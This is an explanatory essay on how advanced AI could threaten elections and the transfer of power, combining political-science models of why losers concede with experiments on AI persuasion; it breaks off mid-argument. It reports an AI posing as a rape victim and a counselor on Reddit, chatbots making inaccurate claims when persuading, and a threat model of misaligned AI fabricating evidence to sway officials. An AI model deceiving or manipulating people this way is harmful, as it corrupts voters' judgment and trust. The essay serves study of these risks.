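# Could advanced AI undermine democratic elections and the peaceful transfer of power, and how a government might respond

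## How elections transfer power and why losing governments leave

A peaceful transfer of power is the handover of a government's offices and powers to the winner of an election, without force or the threat of force. The incumbent is the person or party holding executive power at the time of the election, and the successor is the person or party entitled to take office if the incumbent loses. In long-established democracies the handover is routine. The loser concedes, and ministers, generals and tax collectors start taking orders from the successor within days in Britain and within about eleven weeks in the United States.

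Electoral transfers of power between rival parties are historically unusual. The first took place in the United States in 1801. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, who studied some 3,000 elections going back to 1788, found that sixty-eight countries, including China and Russia, had still never had one by 2008.

For an election to transfer power, votes have to express the voters' own judgment, people have to believe the announced result, including most of those who dislike it, and the loser has to leave office. AI safety researchers study how advanced artificial intelligence could do large-scale harm. Before they turned to elections, they already worried that AI might learn to persuade better than people do and that a small group might use it to seize power. Work on persuasion led them to ask whether voters would keep making up their own minds and trusting the count. Work on seizures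 of power, such as the 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, led them to ask whether a defeated leader would still have to leave.

### Disputes, refusals, backsliding and coups

Many troubled elections still end in a peaceful transfer of power. A result is disputed when a losing side rejects or challenges it. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, found that a losing candidate or party publicly rejected the outcome of one in five elections between mid-2020 and mid-2024. Such complaints may be cynical or justified. After Nicolás Maduro was declared re-elected in Venezuela in July 2024, the opposition candidate contested the result, and the United States, the European Union and several Latin American governments declined to recognize it, as Geo News reported in *Disputed elections becoming a global phenomenon*. Power can still change hands peacefully after a dispute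 if a court or election authority can settle it and the loser obeys the decision.

An incumbent who loses an election may refuse to leave office, with or without claiming fraud. Laurent Gbagbo did this in Côte d'Ivoire after the 2010 presidential election and held on to power until opposing forces captured him in April 2011.

Backsliding is slower and usually starts long before the vote. An elected government removes the checks on its power one at a time, often by formally legal steps. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) used the word more broadly, for any weakening of democratic institutions by the state, including coups, and called the gradual kind "executive aggrandizement". Her leading case is Turkey. A 2010 referendum there let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court, and within six months of a 2014 law on judicial appointments, more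 than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. Elected officials took each step, so opponents found it hard to say when they should start protesting in the streets.

Leaders who erode democracy often still leave office. In *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit*, Corrales and Stokes (2026) identified 27 episodes of democratic erosion in 22 countries since 1999. In 20 of them, the leader left office without completing a move to authoritarian rule. Six of these leaders lost elections, including Viktor Orbán, who was defeated in Hungary in April 2026 after 16 years in power. Another six left because of term limits.

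In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office seizes unlawful power, typically by suspending the constitution all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Bermeo counted five such coups in the 1990s and, among democracies, only one between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. In a military coup, officers remove the executive. Either kind can happen without an election. An incumbent who refuses to leave office is carrying out an executive coup once her legal term has ended and she continues to govern.

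### Przeworski's answer: defeat is temporary and bearable

An incumbent who has just lost an election still commands the army, the police and the treasury. In the opening chapter of *Democracy and the Market*, Przeworski (1991) defined democracy as "a system in which parties lose elections" and asked why the losers accept defeat. He argued that a losing party complies when it expects to do better by waiting for the next election than by fighting now. For that, it needs a real chance of winning later, and its people, money and right to compete must survive the defeat. A democracy is self-enforcing if complying is in the interest of everyone able to defy the result. It has to be self-enforcing because no higher authority can make a country's rulers keep their word.

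In 1999 Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, simplified the argument by supposing that a coin toss decides who governs. The winner takes the larger share of whatever government has to give, and an incumbent who loses the toss leaves office. No one can claim a mandate, because nobody chose the winner, but both sides may still obey the coin. The loser accepts less today in return for a good chance of winning the next toss. The winner allows that toss when her term ends because refusing would start a fight that would be worse for her than a spell in opposition.

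James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, wrote the bargain out as a formula in a 2006 draft of *Self-Enforcing Democracy*. Let p be a party's chance of winning any given election and q its chance of winning a fight that would settle the matter for good. Let α be the share of the country's wealth that the fight would destroy. If the parties value the future alike, each prefers elections as long as

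p ≥ (1 − α) × q.

If a fight would destroy a fifth of the wealth, a party with an even chance of winning it will accept elections as long as it expects to win at least 40% of them. A party with the army behind it, and so a 90% chance of winning the fight, will want to win at least 72% of elections, which few rivals would consider fair. If the fight would destroy half the wealth, the same party will accept winning 45% of elections. On this account, democracy is stable where parties' electoral strength and armed strength are similar, or where fighting would be ruinous for everybody.

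The formula leaves out what happens to the loser personally, which Przeworski considers very important. A Polish communist reformer once told him that winning or losing mattered less than what the party stood to lose. General Pinochet in Chile and white South Africans in 1994 likewise had to consider whether the winners would let them live as ordinary politicians or would jail, exile or kill them. In *Two days in Adam Przeworski's Diary* (2025), he restated the two conditions as duties of the winner. An elected government must not make defeat too damaging for those it has beaten, and it must not make its own removal impossible.

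Both conditions concern expectations, so they can fail without anyone breaking a law. According to an essay on the political science site Good Authority, if one party tries to overturn a result, by violence or by persuading its supporters that a fair count was fraudulent, the other party has reason to think it would never win again under that rival's government. It then has less reason to play by the rules, its rival notices, and both parties stop keeping the bargain.

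Przeworski argued in 1999 that elections have an advantage over choosing governments by coin toss, because votes also show each side's strength. Where people are about equally armed, the count roughly predicts who would win a civil war, so the losers can use it to judge their chances in a fight. He added that this fails when fighting becomes professional and technical, because the size of a side no longer indicates its force. He did not have AI in mind, but a government able to fight or police with few people would be an extreme case.

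### Fearon: elections let citizens act together

In the 2006 draft, Fearon objected to the idea that elections exist to act as a coin toss. If they only settled whose turn it was to govern, they would be needlessly elaborate, and the parties would do better to toss a real coin, weighted to match each side's chance of winning a fight. He also asked why citizens who can make a ruler hold elections by threatening to rebel don't use that threat to demand good government directly.

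*Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2011) argues that without elections, citizens can't coordinate a threat to rebel. If a ruler falls only when enough people rebel at once, and rebelling is dangerous, nobody gains by rebelling alone. Each citizen knows how the government has treated her but has only a vague idea of how it has treated others, so a country full of aggrieved people can fail to rebel even against a ruler who takes everything.

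A fixed electoral calendar and known rules help people coordinate a rebellion. If the ruler cancels the vote or rigs it blatantly, everyone sees it on the same day and knows that everyone else has seen it. The count also combines millions of private experiences of the government into one public number, so a ruler who defies a bad result knows that the public has just learned how many people are against her. In the 2006 draft, Fearon described the result as a line in the sand. Rulers then leave under the threat of rebellion, which is much less harmful to everyone involved than an actual one.

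Fearon considered two ways in which this can fail. First, a faction that controls the army may prefer to fight after losing, and the winners may be unable to buy it off because their promises to pay are not credible once they hold power. His remedy, like Przeworski's, is a party system in which today's losers may win later, although voters then have less control over whoever governs. The second danger is subtle fraud, which doesn't give people the signal to rebel that blatant rigging does, because each person is unsure whether anything happened and whether the neighbors think so too. If an independent organization can observe and announce how discontented the public is, an incumbent may do better by committing to fair elections than by facing periodic revolts.

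### A model of the decision to leave

Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013), in *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*, turned this line of thought into a model that covers both the loser who concedes on election night and the one whom crowds drive out. They took away everything that makes an election binding. Winning carries no reward in the model and losing no legal penalty. The election is only a public signal of how popular the incumbent is, and not a clean one:

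e = popularity + fraud + noise,

where e is the announced result and noise covers everything else that separates the result from the incumbent's real standing, such as an unrepresentative turnout. The incumbent sees e and decides whether to go. If she stays, citizens decide whether to protest.

Leaving office is worth y to the incumbent, a number between 0 and 1, and staying is worth 1 minus the share of citizens who protest. She therefore leaves if she expects that share to exceed 1 − y. Suppose, for illustration, that y is 0.6, so the threshold is 40%. If she expects 30% to protest, staying is worth 0.7 and she stays. If she expects 50%, staying is worth 0.5 and she leaves. These are shares of the people who might plausibly protest, not of the whole country. By high estimates, 300,000 Russians joined the protests of 2011 and 2012, out of a population of more than 140 million. If a million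 people in some country might plausibly protest, the incumbent in this example leaves when she expects more than 400,000 of them to do so.

What a citizen does depends on what he expects of others. Protest has a fixed cost, c, for things like lost wages, and a further cost that shrinks as the crowd grows, because the police can hurt only so many people. Call that second cost k when nobody else comes. Against these costs stands the satisfaction of acting against a leader one dislikes, which is the person's dislike multiplied by b. Little and colleagues read b as the polarization of society. A citizen protests if

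b × dislike ≥ c + k × (1 − share expected to protest).

As a made-up example, let b and k be 1 and c be 0.1. A citizen whose dislike is 0.5 goes out if he expects 80% of the others to go, since his costs are then 0.3, and stays home if he expects 20%, since they are then 0.9. People whose dislike exceeds 1.1 go whatever the others do, and people whose dislike is below 0.1 never go. For everyone in between, the decision depends on how many others they expect to go.

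If enough people will protest only when they expect many others to join, the same election result can lead to either a large protest or a small one. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, because people join when they expect a large protest and stay home when they expect a small one. An electoral rule such as "whoever gets less than half the vote must go" gives them a focal point, a solution people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it too. Suppose the large protest would bring out 85% and the small one 10%, and the incumbent will leave if she expects turnout above 40%. With 48% of the vote, she expects the large protest and concedes the same night. With 51%, she is barely more popular, but she expects the small protest and stays because people now expect each other to stay home.

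So a government can obey an electoral rule although nobody in the model cares about rules. This no longer works if each result can produce only one size of protest. Expected protest turnout then falls smoothly as the incumbent's result improves, and it crosses her threshold for leaving office at a point unrelated to the law. That point might be 44% of the vote one year and 37% after protest has become more dangerous. Little and colleagues call this pattern semi-democratic. Their examples include Slobodan Milosevic in Serbia and Eduard Shevardnadze in Georgia, whom protesters forced out after fraudulent elections that they or their parties had officially won. In Algeria, an opposition party was kept from power after leading at the polls. The Islamic Salvation Front won more than twice as many votes as its nearest rival in the first round of the 1991 parliamentary elections, and the army cancelled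 the second round.

The two patterns also differ in timing. Under a working rule, the loser can be almost certain of a large protest, so she gains nothing by waiting. In the semi-democratic case, she does not know how many people will protest, so she has reason to wait and see the size of the crowd before deciding whether to leave. The same incentives can therefore lead to either a peaceful concession or weeks of confrontation.

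### Why the rule needs informative elections and moderate polarization

Rule-based turnover is possible only where both a large and a small protest could follow the same election result. Little and colleagues identified when this happens by comparing the turnout the marginal citizen needs with the turnout he expects. The marginal citizen is the one whose dislike is only just strong enough to make him protest. On a graph against the strength of feeling that separates protesters from those who stay home, the turnout he needs is a straight line with slope b/k, and the turnout he expects is an S-shaped curve. Where they cross, the turnout citizens expect is the turnout that occurs. If the curve is nowhere steeper than the line, they cross once. If it is steep enough in the middle, they cross three times for some results. The outer two crossings are the large and small protests, and the middle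 one is unstable.

A more informative election makes the curve steeper. When people trust that the count reflects the incumbent's real popularity, they can infer from it what others think of her, and they know that others are drawing the same inference. They can learn little about each other's views from a count that is mostly noise, so they fall back on their own feelings about her.

Polarization makes the line steeper, which weakens the rule. With the numbers above, people whose decision to protest depends on their neighbors fall between 0.1 and 1.1 on the scale of dislike. Raising b from 1 to 4 shrinks that band to between 0.025 and 0.275, a quarter of its former width. In a sharply divided country, nearly everyone has already decided whether to protest against this leader, whatever their neighbors do, so a legal threshold has few people left to coordinate.

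The evidence on whether polarization makes losing voters less willing to accept defeat is mixed. A study of 35 elections in 30 countries, reported by the Open University of Catalonia (UOC), found that the gap between winners and losers in support for basic democratic norms stayed the same however polarized the voters were. The Loop's *Losing the vote, losing the faith* describes research suggesting that polarized voters are less willing to accept defeat. Neither finding bears directly on the model, because it depends on how far people act on their expectations of others, which attitude surveys do not measure.

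The role of information has better support, though it is indirect. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2017), in *Transparency, Protest and Democratic Stability*, measured transparency by how fully governments report economic data to the World Bank. They found that more transparent democracies were less likely to collapse into autocracy and less likely to have their leaders removed by irregular means. Their explanation, which differs from that of Little and colleagues, is that informed voters are better at removing bad leaders at the polls, so they have less need to protest. Economic statistics are also a different kind of information from a trusted vote count. Still, in both arguments, public information helps sustain democracy. Hollyer and colleagues note that in autocracies it instead makes unrest more likely.

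In the model, reports on fraud are a second public signal. They may come from foreign observers, journalists, people with phones or groups running a parallel vote count. A report of heavy fraud leads more people to protest, because it means that the incumbent is less popular than her result suggests. Whatever its content, an accurate report also makes the election result more informative, and so can create the conditions for rule-based turnover where they were missing.

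Little and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their model. Some versions allow two sizes of protest even when the election result is pure noise, so informative elections help but aren't always necessary. Over some range, more accurate monitoring can make the large protest less likely. Citizens may also fail to coordinate on the electoral rule even when they could, because those who expect others to stay passive will stay passive themselves. The model is hardest to test in healthy democracies, where it matters most. The threat of protest there is so credible that nobody needs to carry it out, so an observer sees only a concession speech, which is also what they would see if the loser were simply honorable.

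### Where AI could enter the model

The model has few moving parts, and AI could plausibly act on nearly all of them.

| Part of the model | What it stands for | How AI could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Manipulation of the result | Easier to commit quietly, or easier to detect |
| Noise | The gap between the result and real popularity | Forged evidence could leave people unsure what the count means |
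| Monitoring reports | Observers, news media, parallel counts | Fabricated reports could drown out accurate ones; automated checks could sharpen them |
| b | Polarization | Persuasion could push voters apart or bring them together |
| c and k | The costs of protest | Surveillance could identify everyone in a crowd |
| y | What leaving is worth to the incumbent | She may have to hand over AI that she would rather keep |
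| 1 minus the share protesting | How much protest hurts an incumbent who stays | AI could replace the workers and officials whose cooperation she needs |

Automated surveillance could remove the protection that large crowds give protesters. Large crowds are safer because a state can punish only a limited number of people. Little and colleagues mention reports that Syrian snipers had orders to shoot ten people per protest, which would have made a big march less dangerous for each marcher than a small one. If cameras and software can identify every participant, and penalties follow automatically, the cost that shrinks with the crowd, k, turns into fixed cost, c. Fewer people protest, and the line with slope b/k becomes steeper, just as it does under polarization. With k near zero, nobody has a reason to care how many others come, and the electoral rule can no longer coordinate anyone. This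 could end rule-based turnover even in a country with honest counts and little polarization.

Theories of compliance, including this model, do not address one of the three requirements of a transfer, which is that votes express the voters' own judgment. The model takes popularity as given, regardless of its source. If an AI system persuaded a large part of the electorate to support the incumbent, the count would reflect her popularity accurately, few people would protest, and she would stay in office by the rules.

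### Norms and habit

The main objection to all three accounts is that people do not reason like this. Defeated presidents concede because it is customary, soldiers obey the new commander because the constitution requires it, and few of them have estimated anybody's chances in a civil war. For decades after the Second World War, most political scientists explained stable democracy by culture and shared norms.

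Fearon grants that norms could lead losing rulers to leave office but doubts that it is wise to rely on this. The temptations of power are strong, and in a bitter contest almost any faction can persuade itself that keeping the other side out is right. He thinks norms may matter more among citizens, who may defend elections out of principle as well as interest. It is uncertain how many would. In Gultasli's 2026 interview *Professor Przeworski*, Przeworski cited research by Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik in which only a small share of Americans, about 6% as he recalled, would refuse to tolerate any breach of democratic norms, whatever they got in exchange. He contrasted this with work by Carlos Boix and others, who found that people firmly refuse to give up democracy altogether. If both findings hold, a government could get away with many small violations but would still meet resistance to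 a large one, such as ignoring a lost election.

The best evidence that losing governments leave out of habit comes from Przeworski, although he has argued elsewhere that self-interest is enough to explain compliance and that culture is an unlikely cause. In his historical data, countries held nine elections on average before power first changed hands. The second change took 3.4 more elections and the third 2.3. Democracies also broke down less often as they gained experience of changing governments through elections. Democracy broke down in Germany in 1933 after three such changes, in Chile in 1973 after five and in Italy in 1922 after six. Przeworski found no breakdowns after more than six changes, or more than nine if one counts the Vichy regime, set up in France after the German invasion of 1940.

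Habit could explain these figures, but self-interest explains them equally well. A party that has seen its rival leave office peacefully has reason to expect it to do so again, which makes losing to that rival less risky. Przeworski mostly favors this second explanation, in which parties are least certain of what will follow the first transfer and become more certain with each later one. Wealth is also a possible explanation, since rich countries may have had many peaceful transfers because they are rich. In his 1999 essay, Przeworski reported that democracies with incomes below $1,000 a head had an expected life of about eight years, and that none had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976, at $6,055 in 1985 prices.

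Norms can also work through the interests in the model. An incumbent who would be ashamed to cling to office puts a higher value on leaving, which raises y. A shared belief that losers must go is what makes the electoral rule a focal point. The difference between habit and interest matters when the balance of force shifts. Compliance that is mostly habit should survive the shift, at least for a while, but compliance that is mostly interest lasts only as long as the incentives do. In that case, a long record of peaceful transfers is weaker protection than it looks.

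In February 2025, Przeworski applied his statistical model of democratic breakdown to the United States. Given the country's income and its 23 past changes of party in the presidency, he got a probability of breakdown of 1 in 1.8 million per year. He wrote in his diary that neither this result nor his theory equipped him to understand what he was watching.

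## What superhuman persuasion means and how close AI is to it

An incumbent whose AI could change voters' opinions at will could keep winning elections even if votes were counted honestly. How realistic this is depends on how well AI persuades, and people use terms like "superhuman persuasion" for very different abilities. In October 2023, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" well before superhuman general intelligence (in a post quoted in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Clark (2026) put "superpersuasion" in the title of a newsletter, *Import AI 462*, about experiments in which AI beat expert humans by a few points on a 100-point scale. Others use such terms for an AI that nobody can resist.

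### Three strengths of the claim

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change minds more than the best human persuaders can under comparable conditions. Suppose a town is voting on whether to close its hospital, and the campaign for closure sends residents a chatbot. The weakest claim is that the chatbot wins over more residents than an average volunteer would in the same kind of conversation. A stronger claim, which meets the definition, is that it also beats the best canvassers and debaters the campaign could hire. Such a chatbot might still fail to persuade many residents. The strongest claim is that almost nobody can resist it, and even the hospital's own nurses vote to close it.

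Comparing AI with human persuaders can settle the two weaker claims but not the strongest, which depends on how many listeners remain unpersuaded. AI could outperform every human persuader and still leave most listeners' views unchanged, because human persuaders usually have little effect. Political advertising, on a realistic estimate, shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

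OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's early plan for handling catastrophic risks, graded persuasion similarly. A model rated "medium" was as persuasive as a conversation with a typical person, and one rated "high" matched a "country-wide change agent". A model rated "critical", the only grade OpenAI called "superhuman", could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The company promised not to release any model that still rated above "medium" after safeguards. It dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025, which drew criticism (Fortune, 2025).

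### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

How strongly an AI system persuades is separate from how it persuades. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence that a person can at least in theory resist. If the chatbot shows a resident sound evidence that small hospitals have worse survival rates, it uses rational persuasion. If it stokes her fear of dying in an ambulance until she stops weighing the evidence, it manipulates her, because it exploits a weakness in how people decide. Inventing the survival rates would be deception, a kind of manipulation that creates false beliefs. Threatening to publish her medical records would be coercion, which falls outside persuasion because it leaves her no real choice.

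Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" more narrowly, to mean only giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. The difference matters for elections because a voter who changes her mind for good reasons is still using her own judgment, even if a machine supplied the reasons.

Real conversations mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. True statements can also mislead if the persuader leaves out facts that point the other way. Experiments on AI persuasion therefore measure how much people's views changed much better than whether they changed for good reasons. To judge the latter, most researchers check only whether the AI's claims were accurate.

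### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of superhuman persuasion. It reports four experiments that tested persuasion on 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. The researchers preregistered all four, publishing their plans before they collected data. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

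In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, and the researchers measured every effect against that group, in percentage points of the scale. An effect of 8 points means that average agreement ended up 8 points higher than in the control group, not that 8% of people changed sides.

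The AI persuaders were commercial models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue from information. Their human opponents ranged from ordinary members of the public to world champion debaters. To find gifted amateurs, the researchers held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and kept roughly the best tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the ten proposals they expected to argue best. The top performers won prizes of up to £1,000.

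| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | Three hours of live practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics; about 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research, plus live practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
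| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. Even the best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, below the AI average of 13.9. AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

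Most of the effect wore off within months. In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. AI was still more persuasive, but by only 1.5 points. A campaign would therefore gain far more from a conversation in the last week before an election than from one the previous winter.

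The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. The donations came out of participants' own bonuses, so participants were not just telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that people may treat fractions of a pound quite differently from a real donation. Votes also usually rest on firmer commitments than decisions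 about a small bonus.

### Skill or quantity of information

The coached debaters had two four-hour sessions in which they could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their past conversations had shifted the other person's views, and ask what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

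People could not copy the AI's speed. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. So the researchers added a version of the AI limited to roughly a debater's speed and message length. It waited about 92 seconds before each reply, and they adjusted its instructions daily until its messages averaged about the same length as the debaters'. The difference between this version and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way. The unrestricted AI beat the slowed version by 4.2 points.

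Per word, the AI was about as persuasive as champions who had studied its methods, and perhaps slightly less. Its conversations averaged 6.4 exchanges, compared with 4.7 for the champions, so it wrote roughly a quarter more text for the same result. This is a very high level of skill, but the AI's lead came instead from writing several times as much in the same conversation.

The slowed AI differed from the normal one in both speed and length, so the comparison alone cannot show whether facts or fluency made the difference. Other results suggest it was facts. Slowing the AI cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted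 almost all the variation in how much they persuaded people. Once the researchers accounted for that number, whether the persuader was human made no detectable difference.

An earlier study in *Science* gives better evidence for the role of information because it randomly varied the AI's instructions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, in three experiments with a total of 76,977 British participants. Some models were told only to be as persuasive as they could, and others were told to follow a particular strategy. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be persuasive. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences,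 did worse than those told only to be persuasive, although many political psychologists favor both techniques.

In the same study, giving the models information about a participant's views, and in some versions age, gender and party, added less than half a point to their persuasive effect on average. This casts doubt on the common fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each voter. Conversation mattered more, as chatting with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

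It is still unclear why making more claims is more persuasive, and the 2026 experiments cannot distinguish between the possible explanations. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. In either case, people are responding to reasons. But listeners may also treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims. Deliberately exploiting that shortcut would be closer to manipulation as El-Sayed and colleagues define it.

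### Why the most persuasive AI was less accurate

AI systems that persuade by making many factual claims tend to get a larger share of them wrong. In the 2025 *Science* study, fact-checking software, which the researchers had compared with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. Accuracy was lower in the conditions that persuaded people most. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, and 78% of the time under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that a system combining the best model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points, but about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

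Lies do not necessarily work better than facts. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a model asked for ever more facts may run out of reliable ones and start to use weaker material. A campaign that wanted only to win would then have no reason to lie, but little reason to stop its chatbot from making false claims.

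Voters may be poor at catching the errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied. False claims were also as closely associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned something. Errors may also be more common in arguments for some parties than for others. In a 2025 *Nature* study of voters, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, in every country and with every model tested, although all had instructions to stick to facts.

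### Persuading people about candidates

The *Nature* study, by Lin and colleagues, resembles election persuasion more closely than the policy experiments do. According to Vargiu and Nai, before the 2024 presidential election more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI system that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. One of the researchers told Science in Poland that the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward Trump, and the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. These shifts are about four times the effect that earlier researchers measured for advertisements in 2016 and 2020. The shifts were larger when the AI discussed policy than when it discussed the candidates' personalities.

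Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, similar chatbots shifted opposing voters by up to 10 points. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, said in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that roughly one in ten respondents there changed how they said they would vote. Effects also reached double digits in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. The pattern suggests people are harder to persuade when they already know the choice well, and few Americans in 2024 lacked an opinion of Trump.

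About a third of the effect in the *Nature* study remained after a month, as did 36% to 42% in the *Science* study. In the 2026 follow-up, only 14% of AI's effect remained, but after a median of ten months. Most of the change may fade within weeks and the rest more slowly, although the three studies used different models, questions and countries. Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). They could be on their guard, so a chatbot that hid its purpose might have been more persuasive. They had also agreed to take part and to read what the AI wrote, which most voters have not.

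### Which claim the evidence supports

AI has recently become more persuasive than an average person in text conversations. A 2025 meta-analysis of seven earlier studies, cited by Linch, found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

There is also good evidence for superhuman persuasion in one specific setting, a single text conversation about policy between strangers, with a participant who is paid to attend. The elite debaters and canvassers in the experiments are excellent persuaders, but the experiments included no leading politicians, and no friends or doctors whom the listener already trusted. What counts as "comparable conditions" is also debatable. With equal time and length, AI only matched the best humans. For elections, it makes more sense to let each side write as it normally does, because a campaign that uses AI has no reason to slow it down. The rules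 did hold people back somewhat, since they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, leading movements and capturing public attention. By that definition, he places current AI between the median person and the median professional. He gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have changed the world than to laboratory results. The two judgments are compatible because being very good at debating in text doesn't guarantee having the other skills a politician needs.

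Nobody has shown that AI can persuade almost anyone of almost any view. Even in the 2026 experiments, which instructed the AI to use the strategy that earlier research had found most effective, 52% of the opponents who talked to it still did not support the proposal afterward.

### The case for much stronger persuasion

Developers have barely begun to train AI for persuasion. In the *Science* study, the researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, then sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model. The researchers consider this gain a minimum because their method could choose only among replies written under the same instructions. But the method added only 0.6 points when they used it on the commercial models.

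Ethical rules also limit what the AI can do in most experiments. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran a GPT-4o system on a Reddit forum where users try to change each other's minds. Its accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim and a trauma counselor, and it ranked at the 98th percentile of real users, according to Linch. OpenAI had put the same model at about the 78th percentile when contractors rated its arguments. The two tests differ too much to show how much the lies helped, but a government or campaign willing to deceive could use them too.

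A would-be autocrat also doesn't need AI to be as persuasive as the strongest claim suggests. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that AI could do great damage without being able to make people believe that 1 + 1 = 3. It might be enough to convince an official that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her, and to supply the evidence. Such a claim is not absurd, and she could not easily check it. Some cult leaders and fraudsters already win this kind of trust from a few people, and an AI that combined their methods could tailor its approach to many more.

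### The case for a ceiling

However, the measured gains from bigger models are modest. In the *Science* study, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a 1.6-point increase in persuasion. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would add about 3 points. Better training after the initial stage can matter more, as two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points.

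Adding more information probably has diminishing returns too. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about three times as many claims as its slowed version to gain 4 more points. If each further tripling brought the same gain, another 4 points would take more than a hundred claims in a single conversation, and few people would read them all.

Human psychology may limit how persuasive AI can be. Hackenburg and colleagues cite theories of communication that put a hard limit on how far people can be persuaded. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The much larger *Science* study similarly found that tailoring adds little, but it found a clear benefit from conversation. Distrust also makes people harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias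 in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less able to correct economic misconceptions when people perceived it as politically biased. A chatbot known to work for the incumbent might likewise struggle to persuade the opposition voters she most needs.

These limits apply best to a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. El-Sayed and colleagues worry more about long relationships, in which an AI system can adjust to a person's replies and shift her views in steps too small to notice, without a human reviewing what it writes. A voter who has relied on the same assistant for years for help with taxes and her children's homework may check its political claims less carefully than a stranger's. Repeated conversations could also renew a persuasive effect that otherwise fades within months, though she might instead grow tired of them and stop listening.

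## Whether AI persuasion could decide an election

AI can change many people's minds in conversation without changing who wins an election. The argument that it could decide one has five premises:

1. Conversations with AI change people's political views, and with them their votes.
2. Enough voters have these conversations.
3. The effect lasts until they vote.
4. The other side cannot match it.
5. The total exceeds the winning margin.

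In a two-way race, a side's gain in vote share is the product of three numbers:

gain = share of voters reached × votes changed per voter reached × fraction of the effect left when they vote.

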